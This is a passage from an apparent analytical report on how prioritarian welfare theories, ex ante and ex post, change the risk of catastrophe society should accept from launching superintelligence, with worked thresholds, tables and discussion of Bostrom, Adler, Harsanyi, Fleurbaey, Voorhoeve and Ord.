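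Counting total years of life, the launch gives the younger group an expected lifespan of 10 + 1,400(1 − *x*) and the older group 75 + 1,400(1 − *x*). The plain sum favours launching if

85 + 2,800(1 − *x*) > 160,

which gives a threshold of 97.3%. An ex ante prioritarian who uses the logarithm adds the logs of the two expected lifespans, which amounts to multiplying the lifespans together. The condition becomes

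[10 + 1,400(1 − *x*)] × [75 + 1,400(1 − *x*)] > 80 × 80,

and the threshold falls slightly, to 96.9%.

If the launch carries a 97% risk of catastrophe, it gives each person an expected 42 more years of life. The expected lifespan of the young falls from 80 to 52, while that of the old rises from 80 to 117. The old gain more than the young lose, so the plain sum favours the launch. But the launch creates an inequality, because a catastrophe would leave the young with lives of only 10 years and the old with lives of 75. The young lose from the launch and end up with the worse prospects, so giving priority to the worse off favours caution.

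The effect is small because the expected lifespans are fairly close together. Applying the same logarithm to the final outcomes, where some lives last only 10 years, would lower the threshold to about 73%.

Counting only the years people have left reverses the result. Without the launch, the young have 70 years left and the old have five. With it, both groups can expect 1,400(1 − *x*) years. The old are now the worse-off group, and they are also the group that gains. The plain sum still gives 97.3%, since years already lived cancel out, but the logarithm now gives 98.7%. More sharply curved functions widen the gap between the two methods.

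| Function applied to each person's expected years | Counting total years | Counting remaining years |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Square root | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Logarithm | 96.9% | 98.7% |
| Minus one divided by years | 96.5% | 99.3% |
| Only the worst-off group counts | 95.0% | 99.6% |

However much priority the worse off get, the threshold stays between 95% and 99.6%, because both groups gain in expectation below that range and both lose above it. Every ex ante prioritarian would therefore launch below 95%, though critics dispute that society must accept a gamble whenever it improves everyone's prospects.

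The example assumes that both groups would live to the same age, which Bostrom denies for rich countries. If medical progress would take the 10-year-olds to 90 without AI, the plain sum gives a threshold of 97.0%. Weights based on default prospects favour the old, who have the shorter lives, and raise the threshold to 97.1%. But the full logarithmic rule lowers it to 96.5%, because at risks near these thresholds the young have much worse prospects than the old if the launch goes ahead. So for the choice between launching now and never launching, Bostrom's claim that counting total years favours the launch fails even under his assumption about medical progress.

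### Waiting makes the old worse off

Bostrom's main claim, however, is about timing, and the logarithmic rule supports it. The calculation uses the same two groups and the earlier timing assumptions, with a 60% risk today that falls by a tenth each year. Each group faces a constant yearly death rate, so that if nobody ever launched, one would have an average of 70 years remaining and the other five. The plain sum of expected years is highest with a launch after about 3.2 years. The logarithmic ex ante rule, still counting total years of life, favours a launch after about two years.

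If the launch happened today, the old could expect to live to 635 and the young to 570. If it happened in 3.2 years, the old could expect to live to about 500 and the young to about 777. Waiting improves everyone's odds of surviving the launch, but many of the old die before it. Once the risk is well below the break-even point, most of a person's expected lifespan comes from the years after a successful launch, so the worst-off people are those likely to die before the launch.

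Bostrom makes a similar point about medical breakthroughs that don't depend on superintelligence. If such a breakthrough would let people live for centuries from some future date, anyone who would die before then is especially unlucky. A prioritarian who counts total years of life would give extra weight to the interests of these people, who would prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence.

### If the benefits do not reach the poor

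The argument depends on poor people having less to lose, as well as on age. Bostrom argues that they have fewer years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. The gap in average remaining years is considerably smaller, but it still exists. Poor people can therefore expect both worse lives and earlier deaths, which Bostrom considers a further reason to hurry.

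Under the plain sum, a worse-off person's death counts for less because each year they lose is worth less. Priority has the opposite effect because it gives their losses more weight. Adler shows that when one person's years are all better than another's by the same proportion, the two effects cancel if *g* is the logarithm. If *g* is more sharply curved, reducing the worse-off person's risk of death is worth more than reducing the other's. In a simulation with American data, Adler and colleagues found that a moderate degree of priority favoured saving the young over the old but made income irrelevant to the value of saving a life.

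Poverty is therefore a reason to launch only if success would improve poor people's lives by a larger proportion than rich people's. In Bostrom's model, everyone has the same long life after a successful launch. He notes that citizens of the leading country and people who take part in the launch might gain more than others, but he does not examine this possibility in his paper.

Differences between rich and poor can matter far more than differences in age. Suppose a rich group and a poor group are the same size, everyone has 40 years left, and a year of life for the poor is half as good as a year for the rich. In one version of the gamble, success gives everyone 1,400 years at the rich group's quality of life. In the other, success gives those years only to the rich and leaves the poor as they were. The thresholds below are based on remaining years, adjusted for quality.

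| Function applied to each person's expected years | Everyone gets the long lives | Only the rich get them |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Square root | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| Logarithm | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Minus one divided by years | 98.1% | 32.4% |

When everyone benefits, giving priority to the worse off raises the threshold, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe, by a fraction of a percentage point, because it was already close to 100%. When only the rich benefit, the poor risk death and gain nothing. This barely changes the threshold under the plain sum, because the rich group's enormous gain makes up for it. The threshold drops to 83% under the logarithmic rule and to about a third under the sharpest curve in the table.

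The threshold would recover even if the poor received less than an equal share. If a successful launch only doubled their remaining years, from 40 to 80 at their present quality of life, the threshold would rise from 83% to 88% under the logarithm and from 32% to 66% under the sharpest curve.

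## What changes if priority applies to outcomes instead of prospects?

Ex ante priority leaves the 97.1% threshold of the standard case alone because everyone has the same prospects before the launch. Ex post prioritarianism instead applies the concave function *g* to people's final well-being in each outcome, then averages the totals. If *v*ᵢ(*s*) is person *i*'s well-being in outcome *s*, and *p*(*s*) is the probability of that outcome, the score is

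*W* = Σₛ *p*(*s*) × [*g*(*v*₁(*s*)) + *g*(*v*₂(*s*)) + … + *g*(*v*_N(*s*))].

Applying priority to outcomes instead of prospects can greatly lower the acceptable risk from AI. The size of the reduction depends on how strong the priority is and which life we count as having zero well-being. The numbers below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, proved that five conditions single out this family of rules. When there is no risk, it must be an improvement to help someone at nobody's expense, and also to move well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. Small changes in well-being must not change the ranking abruptly. The choice between two options must not depend on people who fare the same under both, whatever happens,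 so new evidence that Cleopatra led a miserable life should not influence policy today. Finally, society must give each outcome a score and rank options by their expected score.

Ex ante prioritarianism violates the last condition. In the coin toss between Carlie and Dave, each final outcome has a value of 13.4 under the square root function, but the ex ante rule assigns the toss itself a value of 14.1.

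### How priority becomes caution

In the standard case, everyone fares alike in each outcome, so the size of the population cancels out. Launching is better if

(1 − *x*) × *g*(1,400) + *x* × *g*(0) > *g*(40).

With the square root for *g*, this becomes (1 − *x*) × 37.4 > 6.3, and the acceptable-risk threshold falls from 97.1% to 83.1%. A person whose own curvature over life-years was γ = 0.5 would have the same threshold, because among identical people, ex post priority has the same mathematical effect as an individual's diminishing value of life-years.

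Prioritarians care about how badly off people are in absolute terms, so their concern for the worse off matters here even though nobody is worse off than anybody else in either outcome. They give more weight to a year that goes to someone with few years than to one that goes to someone with many, even if everyone else is in the same position. Someone who objected only to inequality would have no such reason to give the catastrophe extra weight.

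Priority also adds to any caution that individuals already have. The usual prioritarian functions belong to the Atkinson family, which has one adjustable number, written here as η to keep it apart from the curvature γ:

*g*(*v*) = *v*^(1−η) / (1 − η), or log *v* when η = 1.

The square root corresponds to η = 0.5, and minus one divided by well-being to η = 2. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, stress that this number is an ethical judgement about inequality and should not be confused with people's own attitudes to gambles. The two still combine in the result. When γ and η are both below 1, the threshold is

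*x* < 1 − (1/35)^((1−γ)(1−η)).

| Priority η | No curvature (γ = 0) | γ = 0.26 | γ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sum of well-being) | 97.1% | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| 0.25 | 93.1% | 86.1% | 82.3% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 83.1% | 73.2% | 68.5% |
| 0.75 | 58.9% | 48.2% | 43.9% |

At Bostrom's main value of γ = 0.26, each person would gain from the gamble at any risk below 92.8%. An ex post prioritarian who uses the square root would refuse it on everyone's behalf at any risk above 73.2%. Adler and Treich acknowledge that this is "paternalistic", because it typically makes the planner more risk-averse than the people affected. The conflict with unanimous preferences is a serious objection to the rule. The rule gives the same score to separate risks of the same size, so its caution does not come from everyone dying together.

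Unequal benefits lower the threshold further. In the earlier example of a rich group and a poor group, the square root gives a threshold of 85.6% ex post and 97.9% ex ante if everyone gets the long lives. If only the rich get them, the thresholds are 74.2% ex post and 93.4% ex ante.

### Children who die young

The two versions of prioritarianism differ much more when the population includes children. The table uses the earlier example of two equal groups, aged 10 and 75. Everyone would live to 80 without advanced AI, and well-being is the total number of years lived. The last two columns show the threshold each group would set if it were the whole population.

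| Function applied to total years | Both groups, ex ante | Both groups, ex post | Only the young, ex post | Only the old, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 97.3% | 97.3% | 95.0% | 99.6% |
| Square root | 97.1% | 90.5% | 83.2% | 99.0% |
| Logarithm | 96.9% | 73.0% | 58.0% | 97.8% |
| Minus one divided by years | 96.5% | 21.1% | 11.9% | 93.4% |

At a 90% risk of catastrophe, the 10-year-olds have an expected lifespan of 150 years, because there is a 90% chance that they all die at 10 and a 10% chance that they all live to 1,410. Under the ex ante rule they count as well off, since 150 is nearly twice the 80 years they would otherwise get. The ex post rule scores the two possible lifespans separately, and the logarithm gives the short one a very low score.

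The young influence the result more because they have much more to lose. A 10-year-old would lose 70 years in a catastrophe and a 75-year-old would lose five. The child's loss is 14 times as large in years and 32 times as large on the logarithmic scale. The gains from success are almost equal on that scale, since both groups would go from 80 years to well over 1,400. The combined threshold is an average of the two groups' thresholds, weighted by the gap between each group's best and worst outcomes. That gap is wider for the young, so the average is closer to their threshold of 58%.

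The logarithmic threshold hardly changes in a more realistic population than one made up only of 10-year-olds and 75-year-olds. If people are spread evenly over every age from birth to 80, and all would otherwise live to 80, the threshold is 74%. At η = 1.5 it is 43%.

At η = 2, however, a death at age *a* scores −1/*a*, so the average score falls without limit as the youngest ages approach zero, and no risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Rounding all ages under one year up to a year gives a threshold of 18%, while rounding only ages under one day up to a day gives 8%. The acceptable risk from AI would therefore depend on how precisely we recorded the ages of babies. The same function makes the death of a day-old baby about 370 times as bad as the death of a one-year-old, which few people would accept. These results are reasons to doubt that a life of no length is the right zero when priority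 is this strong.

### Why the zero point matters

A utilitarian comparing outcomes for a fixed population needs to know only how much each person gains or loses. Adding 100 to everyone's well-being in every outcome would leave the ranking unchanged. An Atkinson function requires more information because its weights depend on ratios of well-being. A small benefit to one person counts *K*^η times as much as the same benefit to someone *K* times as well off. At η = 2, a benefit to someone half as well off counts four times as much.

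"Half as well off" means something only if well-being is measured on a ratio scale, which has a meaningful zero. The Celsius scale has an arbitrary zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Atkinson functions are the only prioritarian functions whose rankings stay the same when the unit changes, such as from years to months. Adler and Treich consider this a strong argument for them, since the choice of unit seems to carry no ethical information. But moving the zero changes the ratios and can change their rankings.

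Adler says well-being has no "natural" zero point. He argues that the zero in an Atkinson function need not be the level of a life exactly as good as never existing, or the higher level at which, on some views, adding a person to the population is neither good nor bad. Adler and Treich suggest setting the zero at or below the worst life in any outcome under comparison, because the function doesn't work properly when well-being is negative. They add that this choice is open to dispute, since a very low zero can imply strange ratios between ordinary lives.

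Suppose a 30-year-old would die at 70 without advanced AI and at 1,430 after a successful launch. The plain sum gives a threshold of 97.1% wherever we put the zero, but the prioritarian thresholds vary widely with that choice.

| Life that counts as zero | η = 1 (logarithm) | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 good years | no risk acceptable | no risk acceptable | no risk acceptable |
| 20 good years | 67% | 19% | 4% |
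| No years at all | 78% | 42% | 18% |
| A life as bad as 30 good years are good | 84% | 58% | 36% |
| A life as bad as 100 good years are good | 89% | 74% | 58% |

The top row is equivalent to counting only the years this person has left. The second row works for a 30-year-old but not for a population that includes children, because anyone who died before 20 would have negative well-being. The third row uses total years of life, as the calculations for the two age groups do.

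In the bottom two rows, zero is a life of suffering that nobody in the example would have. Yet moving from the third row to the last raises the threshold at η = 2 from 42% to 74%, almost as much as lowering η from 2 to 1 does when zero is set at no years. How much risk to accept therefore depends on where zero is set as well as on η.

We could avoid choosing a zero by using a different function, such as the negative exponential −e^(−*kv*), where *k* sets the strength of priority. Its relative weights depend on the difference between two people's lifespans rather than the ratio, so adding the same number to everyone's well-being makes no difference, and the years already lived cancel out for any one person. The standard case gives a threshold of 67% if *k* is 0.01 per year and 14% if it is 0.05. A small benefit counts double for someone whose life is 69 years shorter at the lower value, or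 14 years shorter at the higher value. This is easier to interpret than a hypothetical life of suffering, but *k* has to change if we switch from years to months, and the function gives no basis for choosing its value.

### What priority does to climate policy

Adler and Treich have examined how the two kinds of prioritarianism apply to climate change, which, like accelerating AI, involves present benefits and uncertain future harm. They first assume there is no risk. Priority then weakens the case for cutting emissions if future generations will be better off than we are, because a prioritarian gives less weight to their losses. The social cost of carbon, the harm from an extra unit of emissions expressed as lost consumption, is therefore lower than under utilitarianism.

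Priority also raises the social discount rate, the minimum return that an investment for future people must earn to be worthwhile. Suppose well-being is the logarithm of consumption and no generation counts for less merely because it comes later. Adler and Treich's formula for the prioritarian rate is then approximately

growth rate × [1 + η / log(*c*/*c*₀)],

where *c* is consumption today and *c*₀ is the consumption level that counts as zero well-being. With growth of 2% a year, the utilitarian rate is about 2%. At η = 1, the prioritarian rate is about 2.9% if people today consume ten times the zero level, and about 4.9% if they consume twice that level. As with AI, the answer depends on the zero as well as on the strength of priority.

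Under uncertainty, ex ante and ex post priority can support opposite conclusions. Suppose people today have a well-being of 50, and people in the future are equally likely to have 200 or 20. An extra unit of emissions would lower each future person's well-being by one unit, but only in the bad outcome. A utilitarian would compare this expected loss of 0.5 with a loss of one unit today.

An ex ante prioritarian weights the harm from the emissions according to future people's expected well-being, which is 110, more than twice today's level. With the logarithm, the harm then counts as only 0.23, less than half the utilitarian estimate. An ex post prioritarian weights the same harm according to the well-being of the people who would actually suffer it, which is 20, and gets 1.25, two and a half times the utilitarian estimate.

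Adler and Treich found a similar split in their cake-dividing problem. Suppose the cake is equally likely to be 100 or 300 units, and a group's well-being is the square root of the amount it eats. The planner must serve the first group before learning the cake's size, and the second group gets the rest.

| Planner | Share of the first group | Left over if the cake is small |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 68 | 32 |
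| Ex ante prioritarian (logarithm) | 75 | 25 |
| Ex post prioritarian (logarithm) | 63 | 37 |

The ex post planner is concerned about the outcome in which the second group gets only what is left of a small cake, so the planner saves more for that group. With extreme priority for the worst off, the first group's share would rise to about 85 under the ex ante rule and fall to 50, half of the small cake, under the ex post rule.

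Adler and Treich prove that the ex post planner saves at least as much as the ex ante planner if *g* is an Atkinson function. The condition for the ex post planner to save more than a utilitarian is more complicated, but many standard functions meet it, including the ones in this example. The results also hold with three periods, when the planner learns the size of the cake after the first. Adler and Treich conclude that uncertainty about the future climate is a reason to consume less energy today, and that ex post priority strengthens this reason while ex ante priority weakens it.

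### Infinite weights

Ex post priority can also lead to unlimited caution. In the economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 "dismal theorem" about climate change, if the probability of disasters falls too slowly as their severity increases, the expected value of securing a little more consumption for the future can be infinite. Cost-benefit analysis would then justify giving up almost anything today to provide that consumption.

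Adler and Treich trace the dismal theorem to a common assumption about well-being, which makes an extra unit of consumption infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. A utilitarian can avoid the theorem by choosing a well-being function without this property or by assuming that consumption never falls that far. Prioritarians who use an Atkinson function also multiply the gain in well-being from extra consumption by *v*^(−η), a weight that becomes infinite as well-being *v* approaches zero. The problem therefore reappears at the consumption level where well-being is zero, even if that level is positive. For this reason, Adler and Treich suggest that the theorem may be "a more entrenched problem" for prioritarians.

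Even with an infinite weight at zero, the total can be finite if people are unlikely enough to end up close to zero. In the population spread evenly over all ages, the logarithm gave a threshold of 74% even though some people were only just born, while at η = 2 no risk was acceptable. Prioritarians can also keep every weight finite by placing the zero well below the worst life anyone might have. If the zero is a life as bad as 30 good years are good, the same population has a threshold of 54% at η = 2, though this figure depends on the choice of 30 years.

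## If everyone would accept the gamble, must society accept it?

If launching in the standard case carries a 90% risk of killing everyone, each person would still live 140 more years on average, compared with 40 if nobody launches. Even people for whom additional years have diminishing value, at γ = 0.35, the highest rate Bostrom uses, would come out very slightly ahead. An ex post prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's remaining years would still refuse, because launching scores 3.7 per person and not launching scores 6.3.

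This refusal violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that if every person's prospects are better under one option, that option is socially better. Many philosophers and economists who care about the worse off reject this principle, despite its intuitive appeal. Their best arguments concern gambles that leave some people with much less than others. Those arguments are much weaker in the standard case, where everyone lives or dies together.

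### What follows from ex ante Pareto

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that anyone who accepts three premises must rank options by a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version with an elementary proof. Its premises are:

1. Expected utility ranks each person's prospects. We can give numbers, called utilities, to the possible outcomes for a person so that one prospect is better for them exactly when its expected utility is higher.
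2. Expected utility also ranks options for society, using a separate set of numbers.
3. Ex ante Pareto holds. In this version, an option that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone.

Society must therefore rank options by adding up people's utilities, each multiplied by a fixed weight. If it makes no difference who gets which life, the weights are equal.

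The proof needs only two people, so we can use Carlie and Dave again. Each has a utility of 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. Let *W*(*a*, *b*) be the social value of an outcome in which Carlie has utility *a* and Dave has utility *b*, with *W*(0, 0) = 0. The proof compares two coin tosses.

| Toss | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Carlie *a*, Dave *b* | Carlie 0, Dave 0 |
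| Apart | Carlie *a*, Dave 0 | Carlie 0, Dave *b* |

Carlie has an even chance of *a* in both tosses, and Dave has an even chance of *b* in both. Neither of them has any reason to prefer one toss, so by ex ante Pareto the two are equally good. Society ranks options by expected value, which means that half of *W*(*a*, *b*) must equal half of *W*(*a*, 0) plus half of *W*(0, *b*). Doubling both sides gives

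*W*(*a*, *b*) = *W*(*a*, 0) + *W*(0, *b*).

On Carlie's scale, an outcome with utility 0.7 is as good for Carlie as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. If Dave stays at 0, ex ante Pareto makes the outcome and the gamble equally good for society too, so *W*(*a*, 0) is *a* times *W*(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Dave, and the social value is a weighted sum of the two utilities.

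When we compare the two tosses, the premises exclude any concern about inequality. If *a* and *b* are the same, the first toss always leaves Carlie and Dave equal and the second always leaves one of them better off, yet the premises don't allow us to prefer the first. They also exclude any concern about whether people suffer a disaster together or separately.

### Utility and well-being

Harsanyi took his theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, but it adds up utilities, which need not equal well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that if utility were, say, the square root of well-being, the sum would give priority to the worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree, but think the theorem is still important because it links the right attitude toward inequality between people with the right attitude toward risk within one life. If it is best for each person to be neutral about risks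 to their own well-being, society should be utilitarian. If caution is best for each person, society should give priority to the worse off, but only to the same degree.

For the AI gamble, this means that a society of identical people must use the same acceptable-risk threshold as each of its members. If γ were 0.5, everyone would refuse a 90% risk for their own sake, so society's refusal would not conflict with their preferences. Harsanyi's premises rule out the extra caution that an ex post prioritarian adds to the caution people already have.

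The conflict also depends on having a measure of well-being that does not come from gambles. McCarthy points out in *The Priority View* that we could measure well-being by judging which improvements are larger or by asking which gambles are better for a person, and that the two methods may not agree. The same social ranking can then be utilitarian on one scale and prioritarian on the other. Someone who values years of life by their square root, so that 1,400 years is only about six times as good as 40, can refuse the 90% gamble as a plain utilitarian, but must also deny that the gamble is good for anybody.

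### Giving up a premise

A planner who wants to care about distribution and keep a separate measure of well-being must drop one of the premises. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's paper, the economist Peter Diamond (1967) dropped expected utility for society. His example, given here with numbers from Fleurbaey (2009), *Assessing risky social situations*, involves a prize that only one of two people can have.

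| Option | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann | 4 | 4 |
| Give it to Ann | Bob | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for it | Ann | 4 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for it | Bob | 0 | 4 |

An impartial planner thinks it equally good for Ann or Bob to have the prize. The coin toss leads to one of those equally good outcomes, so it has the same expected value as giving the prize to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

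Ex ante prioritarians also drop expected utility for society, and they can prefer an option that they know will turn out worse. Using the square root, they would score the earlier 80–20 coin toss between Carlie and Dave at 14.1 and a guaranteed 49 for each at 14.0, so they would choose the toss. But however the coin lands, the outcome is worth only 13.4. Fleurbaey describes a change in climate that might help either the tropics or the far latitudes at the other's expense. Everyone's expected well-being could stay the same even though the final distribution was certain to be much worse, and an ex ante egalitarian would have to call the change harmless.

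Fleurbaey also doubts that Diamond's example requires such a drastic remedy. If fair chances matter, losing a fair toss is a different outcome for Bob from never having had a chance, but the table shows both as zero. A planner who includes this difference in the outcomes can prefer the toss and still maximise expected value.

In the standard case, everyone has the same chance of the long life and nobody gets it at another's expense. A planner who shares Diamond's concern for fair chances therefore has no objection to the launch, and an ex ante prioritarian accepts it at 90% however much priority they give to people with worse prospects.

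Ex post prioritarians keep expected value for society and give up ex ante Pareto. In *Inequality and Uncertainty*, the legal scholars Adler and Sanchirico (2006) defend this choice with a case in which Janet and John start out equally well off. One policy adds 900 units of well-being to one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and another adds 400 to each. Each person's expected gain is higher under the first policy, at 450 units against 400. If they start at 100 units each, the sum of the square roots of their well-being is higher under the second policy, at 44.7 against 41.6.

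Adler and Sanchirico think that a concern for equality should be about how people actually end up. The uncertain policy is sure to put one person 900 units ahead of the other, and the gap is just as large when we don't know who will be ahead. They argue that anyone who judges policies only by people's well-being should take the ex post approach, although they call this conclusion counterintuitive. They also prove that the clash with ex ante Pareto is unavoidable, since a planner who applies any welfare function with some concern for equality ex post will in some cases reject a policy that gives everyone better prospects.

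### On whose behalf?

The main argument for ex ante Pareto is that a policy can only be good or bad because of what it does for people. Harsanyi wanted to rule out any appeal to what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state". If a planner turns down the 90% gamble, each person loses 100 expected years, and the planner can't say that anyone else gains. Similarly, in a world with only one inhabitant, an ex post prioritarian would refuse a gamble on that person's behalf even though it was better for them and no one else's interests were at stake.

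Fleurbaey is not a utilitarian, and he accepts that planners may sometimes override everyone's prospects to avoid inequality. But he calls the ex post prioritarian's violation of Pareto "extreme and hard to justify", because it happens even when no inequality can arise. He proposes a weaker principle that applies only when everyone would be equally well off in each possible outcome, which is true in the standard case. He argues that such a population is like a single person taking a risk, so society should follow the expected well-being that all its members share.

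Even defenders of ex ante Pareto usually restrict it. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, sets aside cases in which people have false beliefs, have less evidence than the planner or agree for different reasons. People could easily agree for different reasons about AI. Suppose half the population thinks that the risk of catastrophe is 5% and that success would bring 60 years of life, while the other half thinks the risk is 95% and that success would bring 1,400 years. The first group expects 57 years from a launch and the second expects 70, so everyone is in favour. If the first group is right about the benefits and the second is right about the risk, the launch gives people an average of three years. A planner has little reason to defer to such agreement. The standard case avoids this problem by giving everyone the same odds and the same benefits, but it does not address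 whether the public has actually agreed to anything.

### Deciding as if fully informed

The strongest argument against ex ante Pareto is in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012). Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them both with one of two medicines. The first leaves both children with considerably impaired vision, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The second gives one child full sight and leaves the other with severely impaired vision, worth 0.65. Each child is equally likely to be the one who gets full sight.

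The second medicine gives each child an expected 0.825 and the first gives 0.8, so ex ante Pareto favours the second. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve ask what Teresa would do if she knew which child would keep full sight. If it were Adam, she would be choosing between 0.8 for both children and 1 for Adam with 0.65 for Bill. They assume she cares enough about the worse-off child to choose equal treatment. If it were Bill, she would make the same choice for Adam's sake. Teresa therefore knows that she would prefer the first medicine whatever she learned, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it would be irrational to choose the second merely because she doesn't yet know which child it will be.

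They also imagine a guardian for each child. Both guardians would agree to the riskier medicine, but only because neither knows how it will affect their own child. A better-informed guardian would serve a child's interests better, and if both were fully informed, one would be sure to object. Because the guardians' agreement depended on ignorance, Teresa could not use it to justify herself to the child who lost out.

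The argument persuades only a planner who already gives enough priority to the worse off. A utilitarian Teresa would choose the second medicine with or without the extra information, since its total is higher. So would a prioritarian who applied the square root or even the logarithm to these numbers. A prioritarian who used minus one divided by well-being would give the worse off enough priority to favour equal treatment.

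Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply their reasoning to a US task force's 2009 decision not to recommend routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties. The task force judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the benefits. Without screening, though, some women would die early of cancers that it would have caught. A planner can't name these women but can be fairly sure that they exist. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that doctors acting for individual patients should not recommend a test that is worse for each patient in expectation. But they think public officials must also consider how health is distributed, and so should not treat it as decisive that every woman's prospects are slightly better without screening.

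### When the risk is common

In the standard case, a fully informed planner's choice would depend on whether the launch would succeed. Launching would be better for everyone if it would succeed and worse for everyone if it would fail. Without full information, the planner can't work out what the informed choice would be. Fully informed guardians would either all support the launch or all oppose it.

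Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that their argument has "no bite" when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated or when only one person's interests are at stake. In the one-person case, they think it is reasonable to follow the person's expected well-being. So these two leading critics of ex ante Pareto give no support to refusing the 90% gamble, and their view of the one-person case suggests accepting it.

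In a variant of the gamble, the launch is certain to kill 90% of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years. Each person has the same prospect as before, a one-in-ten chance of a very long life and a nine-in-ten chance of immediate death. But the planner now knows the final distribution of lifespans, though not who will survive. With the square root, that distribution scores 3.7 per person, against 6.3 for leaving everyone with 40 years, and learning who will survive would not change the result. The full-information argument therefore applies fully here, and nine in ten fully informed guardians would object to the launch.

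The argument can still apply when everyone shares a risk of extinction. Suppose a launch has a 40% chance of killing everyone. Otherwise, it gives 1,400 years to a random one person in 20 and only ten years to each of the others. Everyone expects about 48 years, more than the 40 they would get without the launch, so ex ante Pareto favours launching. A planner who averages the square root of each person's years would refuse even if success were certain, because the successful outcome scores only 4.9, compared with 6.3 for not launching. This planner therefore knows that refusing is right whether the launch succeeds or fails.

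The full-information argument does not always apply when people differ. In the earlier population of 10-year-olds and 75-year-olds, a gamble with a 90% risk of catastrophe still improves everyone's prospects, but an ex post prioritarian who applies the logarithm to total years lived would refuse it. A fully informed planner would launch if success was coming and hold back if it was not, so the argument gives no reason to override everyone's prospects, even though the catastrophe would leave some people with much shorter lives than others.

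### Ord's counterexample

Adler and Sanchirico, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, defend overriding people's prospects to prevent inequality. In *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism*, Toby Ord (2015) found cases in which ex post prioritarians override everyone's prospects and also choose more inequality. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, describes one as follows.

| Option | Person | Heads | Tails | Expected well-being |
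|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gamble | First | 4 | 100 | 52 |
| Equal gamble | Second | 4 | 100 | 52 |
| Unequal certainty | First | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Unequal certainty | Second | 49 | 49 | 49 |

The gamble gives both people a better prospect and keeps them equal whatever happens. Under the square root, the gamble's two possible scores average 12, while the certain option scores 6 + 7 = 13, so an ex post prioritarian chooses the certain option. Switching to another concave function doesn't avoid the problem, because Ord shows how to build a similar example for any of them. For the logarithm, the numbers 1, 4, 8 and 16 can replace 4, 36, 49 and 100.

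The AI gamble has this structure if people would live for different lengths of time without a launch. Suppose that half the population would have 30 years left and half would have 50. The launch still gives everyone either 1,400 years or nothing. At a 90% risk of nothing, it improves everyone's prospects and makes their remaining years equal in both outcomes. The square-root prioritarian still refuses the launch and chooses the less equal world, because the highest risk they would accept is about 83%.

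Adler and the philosopher Nils Holtug have replied that prioritarians place no weight on inequality in itself, so Ord's case should trouble them no more than any other violation of ex ante Pareto. Alexandrie finds this unconvincing. Utilitarians place no weight on inequality either, but we still count it against their view that they would rather give one person slightly more than 2 and another 0 than give each of them 1. Many prioritarians also came to their view because they preferred equal distributions and wanted a theory that explained why.

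I put less weight on how people came to the view than on the fact that Ord's example removes one explanation for refusing the gamble. In Adam and Bill's case, Teresa could explain her choice by pointing to the child who would otherwise end up worse off than his friend. An ex post prioritarian who refuses the gamble in Ord's case can't do this, because the option the prioritarian chose is the one that leaves one person worse off than the other.

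Alexandrie's solution is to score each outcome by the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, then average those levels, which removes the extra aversion to risk. Anyone who shares McCarthy's understanding of the priority view can't use this solution, because on that understanding, giving priority to the worse off partly means being more cautious about risk than the people affected. McCarthy concludes that the priority view is false.

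### Respecting people's own attitudes to risk

So far, a better prospect has meant one with higher expected well-being. Another version of ex ante Pareto uses people's own preferences instead. If everyone prefers one gamble to another, society must too. Cibinel shows that this version conflicts with welfarism, the view that only people's well-being matters when we rank outcomes.

Suppose one policy gives 10 units of well-being to one person and 0 to another, with a coin toss deciding who gets which. A second policy gives 5 to each. If both people enjoy risk, they prefer the first policy, so it is better by ex ante Pareto. Cibinel assumes that a policy can be better only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than the alternative. The two outcomes of the toss differ only in who gets the 10, so an impartial planner must treat them alike and conclude that 10 and 0 is better than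 5 and 5. If both people dislike risk, the same reasoning implies that 5 and 5 is better. The amounts of well-being are the same in both cases, so the ranking of outcomes must depend on something other than well-being.

The argument assumes that there is more than one reasonable attitude to risk. Someone who thinks that everyone ought to maximise expected well-being can reject that assumption and keep welfarism. Others might prefer to give up welfarism, but Cibinel proves that a theory that respects unanimous preferences in this way must have at least one of two unattractive features.

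It might give people's well-being different weights according to their attitudes to risk, even when nothing is uncertain. In one of Cibinel's examples, it is better to give 10 units to a risk-neutral person than to a risk-averse one, but better to give 2 units to the risk-averse person. Most people would think attitudes to risk are irrelevant to a choice without any risk.

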